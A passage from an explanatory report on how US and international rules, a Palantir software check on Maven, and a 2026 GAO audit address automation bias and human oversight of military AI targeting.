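Most official texts call for human judgement and training but leave the procedure to the armed forces. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define an appropriate level. It also requires tests of whether a weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt, which is more relevant to deception than a general demand for human control. But the directive is about weapons, so it may not cover planning software that only recommends targets.

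The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. A United Nations group of governmental experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and its drafts have also included measures against automation bias. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

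Training is a sensible demand, but none of these three texts requires reviewers to judge before seeing the machine's answer or to have separate evidence. A force could comply with all three and still have every reviewer consult the same outdated database.

Software changes may do more to address this problem. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a check of the intelligence behind Maven's recommendations, which addresses the failure directly. The check will help only if it compares the database with another source, such as recent images. The Pentagon could test it by entering records it knows are out of date and counting how many the check catches.

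The Pentagon has few people to oversee such work. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the department's responsible AI efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete as of April. A council meant to share lessons across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

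The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Without monitoring, nobody will have the record to tell whether people rely on the system too much or too little.

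Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The audit also measured staffing and compliance, so it can't show whether forces with more oversight make fewer mistakes. The principles come from a 2021 memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.
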